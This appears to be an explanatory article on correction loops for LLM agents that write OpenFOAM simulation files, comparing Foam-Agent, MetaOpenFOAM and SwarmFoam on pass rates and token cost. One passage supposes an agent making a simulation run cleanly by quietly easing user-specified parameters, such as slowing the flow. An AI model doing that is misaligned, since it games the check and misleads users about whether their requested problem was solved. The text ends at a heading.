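# Do correction loops make AI agents more reliable at engineering simulation, and what do they cost?

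## How a correction loop works and how its cost is counted

Engineers use simulation software to predict how air will flow over a wing, or how a bracket will bend under load, before anyone builds either. The solver, the program that does the computing, divides space into small cells and works out the equations of physics in each. It reads its instructions from a set of input files, which take training to write correctly. Several research groups have therefore built agents, software in which a large language model writes the files, starts the solver and receives the result. *SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first open-source multi-agent system of this kind for fluid flow to 2024.

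The first simulation files an agent writes often fail. In a correction loop, the agent runs the simulation and something checks the outcome. If the check finds a problem, the agent corrects the files and runs the simulation again. Whether this makes agents more reliable depends on what the check can detect, and each extra try adds to the cost.

### The files of one case

A case is one simulation task together with the input files that define it. The lid-driven cavity is among the simplest cases in OpenFOAM, an open-source package for computational fluid dynamics (CFD). According to course notes from SHARCNET (2025), a Canadian research-computing consortium, it was the standard first tutorial until version 11. In this case, fluid fills a square box 0.1 m on each side. The lid slides sideways at 1 m/s and drags the fluid into a circulating flow, while the other three walls stay still.

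OpenFOAM's *Lid-driven cavity flow* describes the files, which are in three folders. In the folder `system`, the file `blockMeshDict` defines the mesh with eight corner points, one block of 20 by 20 cells, and a name for each group of boundary surfaces, which OpenFOAM calls a patch. The cavity has three patches: `movingWall` for the lid, `fixedWalls` for the sides and base, and `frontAndBack` for the two faces that a two-dimensional problem ignores. The folder `constant` holds the material data, which for this solver is only the kinematic viscosity, 0.01 m²/s. The folder `0` holds the state of the fluid at time zero, with one file for pressure (`p`) and one for velocity (`U`). Each file gives a starting value for the interior and a boundary condition for every patch.

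Three more files in `system` control the computation. `controlDict` specifies the solver, an end time of 0.5 s and a time step of 0.005 s. `fvSchemes` and `fvSolution` select the numerical methods and their tolerances. Yang and colleagues add a script, `Allrun`, which runs the meshing and solving commands in order.

The settings in these files depend on each other. For example, the time step depends on the mesh. The solver needs a Courant number (the distance the fluid travels in one step, divided by the width of a cell) of no more than about 1. The cells are 0.005 m wide and the fastest fluid moves at 1 m/s, so the step can be at most 0.005 s. Refining the mesh to 40 by 40 cells halves the cell width, so the time step has to be halved too.

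The patch names in the mesh and field files have to agree as well. According to CFD Direct's *How are patches identified in field files in OpenFOAM?*, OpenFOAM matches each patch in the mesh to an entry in the field files by patch name, then by group name, then by a text pattern. If nothing matches, that boundary has no condition, the equations have no definite solution there, and the run stops. In the forum post *Simple Foam(Cannot find patchField entry for movingwall file*, the user odellar's run ended with "Cannot find patchField entry for movingwall" because the mesh file had `movingwall` and the velocity file had `movingWall`. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists missing files, invalid keywords and inconsistent boundary definitions as common reasons why OpenFOAM runs fail.

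### One pass through the loop

Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) publish the loop of their system, Foam-Agent, as pseudocode, and the misspelt patch makes a convenient test of it.

1. One agent turns the user's request into a list of files. Another writes them in the order `system`, `constant`, `0`, with the files already written in its prompt so that names and units carry over.
2. A runner executes the case and collects the logs. If they contain no error, the loop ends in success.
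3. If they do, a parser extracts each error message with its location and severity. A reviewer, which is a language model, receives the errors, the case files and a history of earlier corrections, and proposes a fix. In the example it would point to the mismatch between `movingwall` and `movingWall`.
4. A further model call rewrites the affected files, and the runner starts the solver again.
5. The cycle repeats until a run succeeds or the number of runs reaches a maximum, M.

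The cavity would pass on its second run, after one correction round. It would count towards the final pass rate but not towards first-attempt success.

Studies count the maximum number of attempts differently. In Foam-Agent's pseudocode, M limits solver runs. The first run uses uncorrected files, so M = 10 lets the solver test at most nine corrections. If the tenth run fails, the pseudocode still produces a tenth correction, but the solver never runs it. Yang and colleagues instead limit corrections, allowing 20 after the first run. The difference of one is trivial when the limit is 20 but large when it is two or three.

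### What checks the result

The verifier decides whether a run has passed, and it does not have to be a language model. Foam-Agent uses the solver's log as its verifier, and the reviewer runs only after the log shows a failure.

A log takes no extra work to produce and can be very specific. In one run that Xiao and colleagues describe, the solver stopped at launch with the message "Unknown mixture type perfectGas" and listed `pureMixture` as the supported option. The agent replaced `perfectGas` with `pureMixture` and the run proceeded. But a clean log shows only execution success, meaning that the program finished without a fatal error. Suppose an agent writes a lid speed of 0.1 m/s where the user asked for 1 m/s. The files are consistent and the solver runs to the end, but the fluid moves at roughly a tenth of the right speed.

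Other verifiers can detect some errors that don't appear in a log. A fixed rule can test a stated condition. For example, Xiao and colleagues count a run as complete only if it reaches the required end time. A numerical comparison with a reference solution would reveal the slow lid, but an engineer with a new problem usually has no reference. A second language model can inspect the output without one, but it may make mistakes of its own. Yue and colleagues propose such a check as future work, using a model to compare plots of the flow with the expected pattern.

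Verifiers also differ in how much their feedback helps with the repair. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) analyzes this for short Python programs. It treats the fault as one unknown line and measures feedback in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A crash usually occurs close to the faulty line, but a wrong result appears only after the error has passed through the rest of the program, so comparing the expected and actual values gives the model less information about where to look. A bare pass or fail gives at most one bit, and usually far less. If 1,000 corrections are equally likely, the model needs about ten bits to find the right one, and a failed attempt provides about 0.0014 bits. The same ranking should hold for case files, where an error message containing the patch's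 name is more useful than a report that the pressure is 20% off, and both are more useful than "fail".

### Tokens, model calls and solver time

Each correction round uses tokens, model calls and solver time. Tokens are the units of text (about three quarters of an English word each) by which providers bill for a model. The number of model calls matters for waiting time and rate limits; a Foam-Agent round takes at least two, one to diagnose and one to rewrite. Solver time has little to do with the other two. The cavity needs 100 time steps on 400 cells, a trivial computation, but Yue and colleagues also set up a three-dimensional cavity with a million cells, split into 32 parts for a supercomputer. A misspelt patch name uses about the same number of tokens in either case, and almost no solver time because the run stops at the start. An error that shows only in the final flow field takes a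 full run every time.

Failed cases use up all three as well, so the most useful single figure is the cost per solved case, which is the total cost of all cases, including failures, divided by the number that passed. Published averages often measure something else. Yang and colleagues multiply input, "thinking" and output tokens by their prices, add up all cases and divide by the number of cases tried. This gives the cost per attempted case, although they describe it as the cost of completing one. Dividing it by the pass rate gives the cost per solved case. For example, an average of $0.10 per attempted case at a pass rate of 50% means $0.20 per solved case.

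Average costs are noisy because the same task can cost very different amounts from run to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

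### What a cap buys

A simple model shows how a limit on attempts trades cost against reliability. Suppose that the agent can never solve a share *u* of the cases, and that each attempt at any other case succeeds with chance *q*, whatever happened before. A solvable case fails *K* times in a row with probability (1−*q*)^*K*, so the pass rate after at most *K* attempts is

$$P(K) = (1-u)\left(1-(1-q)^K\right)$$

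The mean number of attempts per case is

$$A(K) = \frac{(1-u)\left(1-(1-q)^K\right)}{q} + uK$$

The first term covers the solvable cases. Such a case reaches attempt *j* only if the *j*−1 attempts before it failed, which has probability (1−*q*)^(*j*−1), and adding these up from 1 to *K* gives the fraction. The second term covers the unsolvable cases, which always use all *K* attempts. With *u* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5:

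| Cap *K* | Pass rate | Attempts per case | Attempts per solved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 89.9% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 3.8 | 4.2 |

For 1,000 cases, raising the cap from one attempt to three takes 875 more attempts and solves about 338 more cases. Raising it from ten to twenty takes about 1,000 more attempts and solves less than one more case on average, because nearly all of the extra attempts go to the 100 cases that no number of attempts will fix.

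In the table, the pass rate rises by 34 percentage points from *K* = 1 to *K* = 3, which is a 75% increase relative to the *K* = 1 rate and a 61% fall in the share of failed cases. Changes in percentage points therefore need to be labeled differently from relative changes, but the distinction is not always clear in papers. Yang and colleagues report one difference in pass rate as +30% and another as −54.02%, and the figures fit whole numbers of cases only if the first is in percentage points and the second is relative.

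The weakest part of this simplified model is its assumption that *q* is constant. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven language models up to five attempts at each of 164 short Python problems. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 110 (67%) on the first attempt. On later attempts it solved 10 of the remaining 54 (19%), 4 of 44 (9%), 1 of 40 and 1 of 39 (about 3% each). The success rate fell partly because the easier problems were solved first, and a model may also repeat the same wrong idea. Either way, anyone who estimates *q* from the first attempt will expect too much from the later ones. A flat curve also doesn't give *u* exactly, because some of the 38 problems Llama left unsolved might have been solved with a different kind of retry.

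### Why tokens can grow faster than rounds

Later attempts often cost more than earlier ones, although the count so far has priced them all the same. The model keeps no memory between calls, so any earlier material it needs must be sent again. OpenAI's documentation describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, and when a developer chains responses together, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again. In Foam-Agent, for example, from the second failure on, the reviewer receives a reference case, all the current files, the new log, and the logs and analyses of every earlier attempt.

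Suppose the fixed part of that prompt has *b* tokens and each round adds *h* tokens of history. Over *n* rounds the total input is

$$bn + \frac{h\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

With *b* = 10,000 and *h* = 2,000 (round numbers for illustration), ten rounds take 190,000 tokens and twenty take 580,000, about three times as many. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) makes the same calculation for long conversations in which each turn adds 500 tokens. Resending everything takes about 6 times as many tokens over 100 turns as limiting the input to 4,000 tokens per turn, and about 13 times as many over 200.

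Caching makes the bill grow more slowly than the token count. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored computation for that text, and *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) prices cached input at a tenth of the rate for uncached input. The discount depends on how the developer arranges the prompt. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that reuse drops to 1% or lower in applications that frequently reorder or replace their context. Foam-Agent's prompt starts with the reference case and puts the case files before the history. Because the case files change with every correction, a cache of this kind could reuse the reference case but little of what follows.

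Unsolvable cases use even more tokens because they reach the late rounds, where prompts are longest. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in software repair. The eight models they tested generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The gap was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

### A fair comparison

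The formula for *P*(*K*) does not require feedback. An agent that discarded each failed case and started again from the user's request, with the same *q*, would also go from 45% to 79% in three attempts. A study that compares a correction loop with a single attempt therefore measures the combined value of feedback and trying again. The fair comparison is with the same number of fresh attempts without feedback, stopping at the first that passes. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) sets the budget in output tokens instead of attempts, and calls fresh samples under that budget the "true competitor" of repair.

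A correction loop can beat one baseline and lose to another. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested small code models on 378 short Python tasks with up to eight retries. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, returning the failed program with its test output raised the pass rate by 12.2 percentage points over a single attempt. Asking again without mentioning the failure raised it by a further 6.1 points and used about half the output tokens. Verma attributes this difference to anchoring, because models that had their failed program in the prompt returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. At 7 billion parameters, the two approaches tied.

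Larger models seem to make better use of feedback. Arimbur compared five attempts that used error messages with five fresh attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems by repair and 90.9% by resampling, with less than half the tokens, while the 8B model did slightly better by resampling. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh attempts ran with more randomness than the repairs. An earlier paper, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), found that repair did not always beat fresh samples at an equal budget, especially when the budget was small.

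Adnan and Kuhn took 1,014 tasks that a repair loop had failed to solve in six model calls and drew six fresh samples for each, which solved 22.4% of the tasks. Repair loops therefore leave some solvable tasks unsolved. The result does not show that resampling is better overall, because the test excluded every task that the loop had repaired and fresh samples might have missed.

All of these experiments used short programs, and repair may have a larger advantage over starting again in simulation. OpenFOAM's logs often contain the name of the faulty file and keyword, and a fresh attempt means rewriting seven or eight files, while a correction may change only one. Because of this difference, equal numbers of attempts do not use equal numbers of tokens or model calls, and researchers have to state which of the three they hold equal. The ablations of Foam-Agent and SwarmFoam, which remove one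 component to measure its contribution, hold none of them equal. Both switch off the reviewer and leave the agent with a single attempt, so the measured gain from the loop includes the gain from trying again.

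## Foam-Agent: 110 fluid-flow cases with and without a reviewer

An earlier system, *MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives some evidence on how much of a loop's gain comes from feedback and how much from trying again. It splits each OpenFOAM case among four roles. An Architect plans the files, an InputWriter writes them, a Runner starts the solver, and a Reviewer reads any error and tells the InputWriter what to change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of eight tasks adapted from OpenFOAM's tutorials, using GPT-4o and at most 20 iterations. A run passed if it reached its end time and a person confirmed that it met every requirement in the request. The system passed 85% of the runs, and the average run used 44,045 tokens and cost $0.22.

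Without the Reviewer, the pass rate was 27.5%. Five of the eight tasks failed in all ten runs, so a user who started afresh ten times would have solved only three tasks, using about 157,000 tokens on each. With the Reviewer, a single run solved those five tasks 40% to 100% of the time, so feedback helped on tasks where repeated attempts did not. The comparison is slightly biased against repetition, because Chen and colleagues set the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to 0.01, and ten fresh attempts at that setting are probably very alike.

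In one of the five, a simulation of turbulence in a box, the first run stopped because the mesh file had no entry called `neighbourPatch`. After the InputWriter rewrote that file, the second run got further but stopped because a patch was missing from the velocity file. The third run passed. MetaOpenFOAM's Reviewer begins each round by deciding whether the fault is a missing file or wrong contents. When Chen and colleagues removed that step, the same task never passed. The system kept rewriting existing files when it needed a new one, reached the limit of 20 iterations every time, and used 165,196 tokens per run instead of 12,667.

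MetaOpenFOAM scored well below 85% on a larger set of cases. In *Foam-Agent 2.0*, Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) ran it on 110 cases, and it completed 55.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17.3% with GPT-4o, the model Chen and colleagues had used. It scored lower even though the new test was easier, requiring only that the simulation run. Yue and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, so they may not have set it up as well as its developers would have. But the 85% also came from only eight tasks, which are very few for predicting performance on others.

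### How Foam-Agent's reviewer makes a correction

Foam-Agent has the same four roles, and version 2.0 adds agents for meshing and plotting. Each correction round uses two model calls. The first may only diagnose the error. Yue and colleagues print its full prompt, in which they tell the model to propose ideas without editing any files. They also tell it that if OpenFOAM reports that a keyword such as `div(phi,(p|rho))` is undefined, it should define exactly that keyword and not read the vertical bar as "or". The second call returns complete new versions of the files that need to change.

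After a repeated failure, the diagnosis prompt also asks for a different approach from the earlier attempts. This is meant to prevent cycles in which a model undoes its last correction and brings back an old error. The published ablation removes the whole reviewer at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of the history alone. MetaOpenFOAM's results suggest that repetition is a problem. At a temperature of 0.01, it kept making the same errors on its two hardest tasks. Raising the temperature to 0.5 lifted the pass rate from 60% to 90% on the lid-driven cavity and from 40% to 90% on a cavity with heated walls, but cut it from 100% to 30% on the turbulence task. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a low temperature and raising it only when the system gets stuck.

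Both of Foam-Agent's correction prompts also tell the model not to change any parameter the user specified. Without this rule, an agent could often get a simulation to run without errors by making the problem easier, for example by slowing the flow. The pseudocode has no step to check that these parameters stayed the same.

### What the reviewer added

Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CFDLLMBench*, built the 110 cases by varying the boundary conditions and parameters of 11 OpenFOAM tutorials. The cases now form the basic part of a benchmark called FoamBench. A typical case has six or seven files, with 300 to 600 lines in total, and the request specifies which solver to use. Foam-Agent looks up similar cases in a database of OpenFOAM tutorials, and its prompt tells the model to use a closely matching one as a template. Because the agent can find worked examples close to these tasks,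 success rates should be lower for an engineer with a new design. About ten cases come from each tutorial and may well fail together, so the set provides less information than 110 unrelated cases would.

The 110 cases were scored on execution success only, as Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) state in the workshop paper *Foam-Agent*. (When Somasekharan and colleagues also required the flow to match a reference solution, the best rate was 34%.)

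The ablation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with a limit of ten reviewer loops. Yue and colleagues tested the system with and without the reviewer at two sampling temperatures. They also tested it with and without writing the files in a set order.

| Temperature | Files in order | Success, no reviewer | Success, reviewer | Tokens, no reviewer | Tokens, reviewer | Mean reviewer loops |
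|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 48.2% | 86.4% | 282,056 | 309,873 | 0.90 |
| 0 | yes | 56.4% | 88.2% | 314,670 | 332,324 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | no | 45.4% | 86.4% | 282,034 | 356,272 | 1.87 |
| 0.6 | yes | 57.3% | 88.2% | 314,922 | 334,303 | 0.96 |

With the reviewer on, Foam-Agent solved 34 to 45 more cases, a gain of 31 to 41 percentage points. That is far more than chance could plausibly explain, even if similarities within families reduce the effective number of cases. Some of the gain may come from trying again, but probably not much, because at temperature 0 a fresh attempt would produce much the same files.

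The same paper has a number that makes the reviewer look even better. The code for another system, OpenFOAMGPT, had not been released, so Yue and colleagues used Foam-Agent without its reviewer as a stand-in. They report 37.3% for it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their ablation gives at least 45.4% for Foam-Agent without a reviewer. The 37.3% is probably left over from the first version of the paper, which has the same number. Subtracting 37.3% from 88.2% gives a gain of 51 points, about 20 more than the ablation supports for the full system.

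In that first version, the reviewer raised execution success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.3% to 83.6%, recovering a net 51 of 69 failed cases. With GPT-4o, it raised success from 45.5% to 59.1%, recovering a net 15 of 60. GPT-4o succeeded more often on the first attempt but was much worse at repairing failures, so a model's first-attempt success is a poor guide to how well it will do in a loop.

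### The cost of a solved case

Yue and colleagues do not give a unit for their token counts, but the counts must be averages per case, since 282,056 tokens would be too few to write the files for all 110 cases. On that reading, the reviewer raised token use by 6% to 26% and the number of solved cases by 54% to 90%. Token use per solved case therefore fell by about a third, from between 550,000 and 620,000 without the reviewer, depending on the configuration, to between 359,000 and 413,000 with it.

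The reported means of 0.79 and 0.96 correction rounds per case most likely cover only the cases that passed. At a success rate of 88.2%, 13 of the 110 cases failed. If each of those had gone through at least nine rounds before reaching the limit, they alone would have brought the mean over all 110 cases to at least 1.06, which is higher than either reported mean. If the means do exclude failed cases, the passing cases that needed repair took about two to four rounds each.

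The token averages may omit the failures too, which would understate the loop's token use. As a rough upper estimate for the configuration at temperature 0 with ordered files, suppose that each of its 13 failures used a full first draft plus ten rounds at 40,000 tokens each, the highest per-round figure the table implies. The configuration would then have used about 430,000 tokens per solved case, still well below the 558,000 without a reviewer.

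MetaOpenFOAM's loop saved much less, reducing the tokens used per solved case only from about 57,000 to 52,000. Its first drafts averaged 15,661 tokens, so abandoning a failed one wasted little, but failures in the loop used far more. The cavity with heated walls, which passed four times out of ten, used 45% of all the tokens for the eight tasks. Each success on it took about 392,000 tokens, compared with 12,863 for a simpler cavity that passed every time without correction. Foam-Agent uses around 300,000 tokens on a first draft and perhaps a tenth of that on a correction, so repair is much more worthwhile there.

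A reviewer can increase running time as well as token use. MetaOpenFOAM's average running time rose from 126 to 271 seconds with the Reviewer, on cases small enough to finish in minutes. The Foam-Agent ablation includes token and loop counts but not running times, although Yue and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs of a complex simulation may be impractical when time is short.

### What a better first draft is worth

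The reviewer also makes the rest of the system seem to matter less. Foam-Agent searches four indexes, which cover the structure of the tutorial cases, the details of their files, their run scripts and OpenFOAM's commands. Yue and colleagues compared this with searching a single index, with both at temperature 0.6. The four indexes raised execution success by 12.7 percentage points without the reviewer (from 44.6% to 57.3%) and by 3.6 points with it (from 84.6% to 88.2%). Writing the files in order added 8 to 12 points without the reviewer and about 2 with it. A developer who tested only the complete system could easily conclude that neither feature was worth having.

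This gain shrinks partly because a system that already solves most cases has few left to fix. But better retrieval cut failures by nearly a quarter both times, from 61 to 47 without the reviewer and from 17 to 13 with it. The second drop is only four cases, though, and could easily be chance.

Yue and colleagues argue that, with the reviewer on, the main benefit of ordered writing is fewer correction loops. The mean fell from 0.90 to 0.79 at temperature 0, and from 1.87 to 0.96 at temperature 0.6. Whether this saves tokens depends on how bad the unordered drafts were, because putting the earlier files in each prompt adds about 33,000 tokens to a first draft. At temperature 0.6, the reduction in loops more than offset this, and total use fell by 22,000 tokens. At temperature 0, there were few loops to eliminate, and total use rose by 22,000 tokens.

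Avoiding a correction round saves more time when the solver is slow. In the README of csml-rpi's *Foam-Agent* code repository, the developers recommend writing the files in order for long simulations and supercomputer jobs. For short local runs, which are quick to retry, they recommend writing all the files in parallel, so the model writes each one without seeing the others.

With better retrieval, the mean number of loops rose from 0.73 to 0.96, even though more cases passed at the first attempt. This may be because good reference material prevents the easy mistakes and leaves the reviewer with the hard ones. If the averages cover only solved cases, each repaired case took about one and a half loops with one index and nearly three with four. A low average number of loops therefore does not by itself show that the first drafts were good.

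The loop also cannot fix a first draft that is too poor. When Chen and colleagues removed retrieval from MetaOpenFOAM and kept the Reviewer, none of the eight tasks passed, despite using an average of 19.2 of the 20 allowed iterations. In a test of flow through a channel called pitzDaily, the solver reached the end time, but on a cube of 20 by 20 by 20 cells instead of the channel. GPT-4o apparently needed more information about OpenFOAM's files than the error messages provided.

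### Ten loops or twenty-five

The 88.2% result was obtained with a limit of ten correction loops. The current software allows 25, and MetaOpenFOAM's limit is 20. The README has results for both of Foam-Agent's limits with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the basic cases, success rose from 85.45% with ten loops to 100% with 25, a gain of 16 cases. Success was 100% with either limit on FoamBench's 16 advanced cases, which experts wrote from scratch instead of adapting tutorials.

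This gain from late attempts is much larger than the simple model of a cap would predict. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a system that solves 85.45% of cases in ten attempts and nearly all of them in 25 would solve only about one in six at the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved more than half at the first attempt, so a newer model is unlikely to do that badly. Most cases probably passed early while a small group of hard ones needed many rounds, and a limit of ten attempts would stop the loop too soon for that group.

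Even with 25 loops, GPT-5.4 reached 45.45% on the basic cases and Claude Haiku 4.6 reached 54.55%, both below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with ten. However, csml-rpi do not define success in the README, and a stricter test than execution would explain why even Opus 4.6 scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same limit. The number of cases may also differ, since the 87.88% listed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches 29 out of 33 but no whole number of cases out of 110. The README also gives no token counts or running times, so the tokens and time needed for those last 16 cases are unknown.

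## SwarmFoam: one error at a time, with a limit of twenty rounds

The case files that MetaOpenFOAM resends quickly increase its input tokens. Chen and colleagues counted about twice as many input tokens as output tokens for a cavity that passed without correction, and nearly ten times as many for the cavity with heated walls, which averaged 16.3 rounds.

Yang and colleagues designed SwarmFoam to use fewer resources in each round. After a failed run, it looks for the cause of one error and rewrites one file.

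### How SwarmFoam picks the error

SwarmFoam has six agents. The Architect, InputWriter, Runner and Reviewer do much the same jobs as in MetaOpenFOAM. An Observer interprets the user's request, including any picture of the geometry, and a ParaMaster writes the code that plots the results. When a run fails, the loop goes through these steps:

1. The Reviewer checks for two known problems. If the meshing program left no log, or the mesh is of poor quality, the Reviewer asks for a new `blockMeshDict`. If the error concerns the precision of time values, a dedicated routine handles it.
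2. Otherwise, the Reviewer deletes the files that the run produced and takes the first error from the logs.
3. A language model classifies this error as a missing file or a format error. Format errors include wrong syntax, unsuitable settings and missing keywords.
4. A further diagnosis, specific to the type of error, gives a cause and the path of one file. The InputWriter corrects or creates that file, and the Runner starts the case again.

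In a simulation of a burning methane jet, for example, the Reviewer traced the first error to a missing `rhoFinal` entry in `fvSolution`. The InputWriter then rewrote that file.

SwarmFoam starts with the first error because later ones are often its consequences. For example, if meshing fails, the solver has no mesh to work on and fails too. The meshing program and the solver write separate logs, and a model that receives both error messages may waste effort on the solver's, which is accurate but useless for the repair.

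Foam-Agent's reviewer, by contrast, receives all the error logs and case files, according to the prompts that Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) published, and a single round can rewrite several files. Yang and colleagues say MetaOpenFOAM does the same, but this is less clear because its published prompt contains one failed command and the resulting error.

Correcting one file at a time takes more rounds when a case has several independent faults. Suppose the lid's name is misspelled in both the pressure and velocity files of the lid-driven cavity. Foam-Agent could correct both files in one round, but SwarmFoam would probably correct the first, run the solver, get a similar error from the other file and need a second round. The extra round takes little time here, but it would take much more if the second fault appeared only after hours of computing. Yang and colleagues accept that their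 method may raise the number of rounds, and their limit of 20 leaves plenty of room for extra rounds, which a limit of two or three would not.

### Results on 25 cases

Yang and colleagues tested SwarmFoam on ten cases described in text alone and 15 described in text and a picture. They included flows of one and two fluids, combustion, and the flow of conducting fluids in magnetic fields. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SwarmFoam passed 21 of the 25 cases (84%): eight of the ten text cases and 13 of the 15 picture cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 94%, which is too wide to rank SwarmFoam above or below Foam-Agent, which scored 88.2% on other cases.

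The loop stops when the logs contain no error, and Yang and colleagues list a check on the quality of the results as future work. They show flow fields from a few cases and report good agreement with the actual results, but give no figure for the error. The request for one of these cases was for a "2D RANS simulation" using icoFoam. RANS is a way of modelling turbulence, but icoFoam solves only laminar (non-turbulent) flow, so no run could have met the whole request.

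The comparison with Foam-Agent used the ten text cases, with DeepSeek-Chat as the model for both systems. SwarmFoam used 83.85% fewer tokens per case, and Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rate. The pass-rate finding is weak. SwarmFoam passed eight cases with Gemini, a pass rate 30 points higher than with DeepSeek-Chat, so it seems to have passed only five with DeepSeek-Chat. If so, a standard significance test would find no significant difference if Foam-Agent had passed any number of cases from one to nine.

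The first-error rule probably explains only part of SwarmFoam's saving in tokens, although Yang and colleagues attribute all of it to the rule. In Foam-Agent's own ablation, the reviewer raised token use by 6% to 26%, so removing corrections entirely would have saved at most about a fifth. Corrections would have used a larger share with DeepSeek-Chat, which failed more often. But even if half of the cases had gone through ten rounds at 40,000 tokens each, on top of first drafts of 300,000 tokens, corrections would have made up only about 40% of the total. To save 84%, SwarmFoam must also use far fewer tokens to write its first drafts.

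Yang and colleagues describe two ablations of SwarmFoam, one without the picture-reading step and one without the whole correction loop. Neither directly tests the rule of handling one error at a time. A direct test would compare a run that gives the system only the first error with a run that gives it all of them.

SwarmFoam's comparison of models also shows why token use per attempted case can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which generates "thinking" tokens before it answers, used 20.86% more tokens per attempted case than DeepSeek-Chat. Because it solved eight cases to DeepSeek-Chat's five, it used about 24% fewer tokens per solved case.

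### What a solved case costs without the loop

When Yang and colleagues switched off the Reviewer, token use fell by 30.95% and the cost of model calls by 40.63%. They also report "a 60% reduction in the pass rate", which could mean a relative fall of 60% or a fall of 60 percentage points. The two readings give different costs per solved case. The table starts from the full system's 84% pass rate and gives tokens and cost as multiples of their values with the Reviewer on.

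| Meaning of "60%" | Pass rate without the loop | Tokens per solved case | Cost per solved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 33.6% | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Percentage points | 24% | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |

The cost in the last row, for example, is the remaining cost divided by the remaining share of passes: 0.594 ÷ (24/84) = 2.1.

The 60% fall more likely means percentage points, because that would leave a pass rate of 24%, or exactly six of the 25 cases, while a relative fall would leave 33.6%, or 8.4 cases. A fall of 60 points also gives whole numbers if the ablation used only the text cases (from eight passes to two) or only the picture cases (from 13 to four). The cost per solved case without the loop would then be about 2.4 times as high as with it for the text cases, or 1.9 times as high for the picture cases. A relative fall is still possible, because it gives whole numbers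 for the ten text cases with DeepSeek-Chat (from five passes to two).

The loop lowers the cost per solved case on all of these readings. Corrections account for about 41% of total spending on the model. If they raise the pass rate from 24% to 84%, each additional solved case costs about a quarter as much as a case solved without the loop. If they raise it from 33.6%, each additional case costs just under half as much. The loop would raise the cost per solved case only if SwarmFoam passed more than about 50% of cases at the first attempt.

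The loop cut tokens per solved case by 42% to 59% in SwarmFoam, compared with about a third in Foam-Agent and less than a tenth in MetaOpenFOAM. The three systems used different models and cases, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Cost fell more than token use in the ablation, so correction tokens were about 1.5 times as expensive as first-draft tokens. A likely reason is that corrections involve more thinking and output, which providers charge more for than input. Token counts alone would therefore understate the cost of SwarmFoam's loop. Neither measure includes solver time for up to 20 additional runs.

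### How the limit affects the averages

Yang and colleagues describe their "Iterations" figure as the average number of corrections needed to complete a case successfully. Their formula also includes the failures:

$$\text{Iterations} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i + 20m}{n+m}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases that passed, *k*ᵢ is the number of corrections that case *i* needed, and *m* is the number that failed. Every failed case counts as 20 rounds, the maximum allowed. With four failures in 25 cases, the average would therefore be 4 × 20 ÷ 25 = 3.2 rounds even if all the other cases passed at the first attempt.

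The average therefore depends on the limit as well as on the agent. If the limit were 40 and the same four cases still failed, the average would rise by 3.2 rounds, even though the agent would be no worse at repairing errors. This also makes averages from different papers hard to compare. For example, Foam-Agent's average of 0.79 rounds would rise to about 1.9 if each of its 13 failures counted as ten rounds, which is its limit.

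The experiment on reading pictures shows how strongly failures can affect this figure. Normally, SwarmFoam's Observer writes a description of the geometry in a picture, including dimensions, corner coordinates and boundary types, and the InputWriter uses it to write the mesh file. Yang and colleagues also tried giving the picture directly to the InputWriter, which shortened the prompt and removed a model call. They expected this to be cheaper.

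Without the written description, the model lost much of the geometry, and most cases ran to the limit of 20 rounds. The pass rate fell by 54.02%, which corresponds to a drop from 13 of the 15 picture cases to six. The average number of rounds rose by 150.79%, and token use nearly doubled. With fewer cases solved, the number of tokens used per solved case rose to about four times what it had been.

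The money cost may have risen even more. Yang and colleagues say in their discussion that it also nearly doubled, but they say in their conclusion that the written description reduced it by 61.54%. If the 61.54% figure is right, the direct method cost 2.6 times as much per attempted case, and between five and six times as much per solved case.

The averages were probably 6.3 rounds with the description and 15.8 without it, the only values with one decimal place that match both the reported increase and the number of failures. Seven more failures, each counted as 20 rounds, account for 9.3 of the 9.5 additional rounds. The cases that passed also became harder to repair, needing about 9.5 rounds each instead of 4.2, but too few passed for this to change the average much.

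Even with the better method, the two picture cases that failed used 40 of roughly 95 rounds, while the 13 that passed used about 55. A lower limit would have saved some of those 40 rounds, but it might also have stopped some cases before they passed. The average of 4.2 rounds per passing case doesn't rule this out, because one of those cases could have needed 15.

More rounds also could not easily recover what the model had missed in the picture. A log can show that a mesh is invalid, but it doesn't contain the dimensions in the user's drawing. Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit with coding agents, which had more trouble with an obstacle missing from the mesh than with faults that appeared in the logs.

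### Which errors kept coming back

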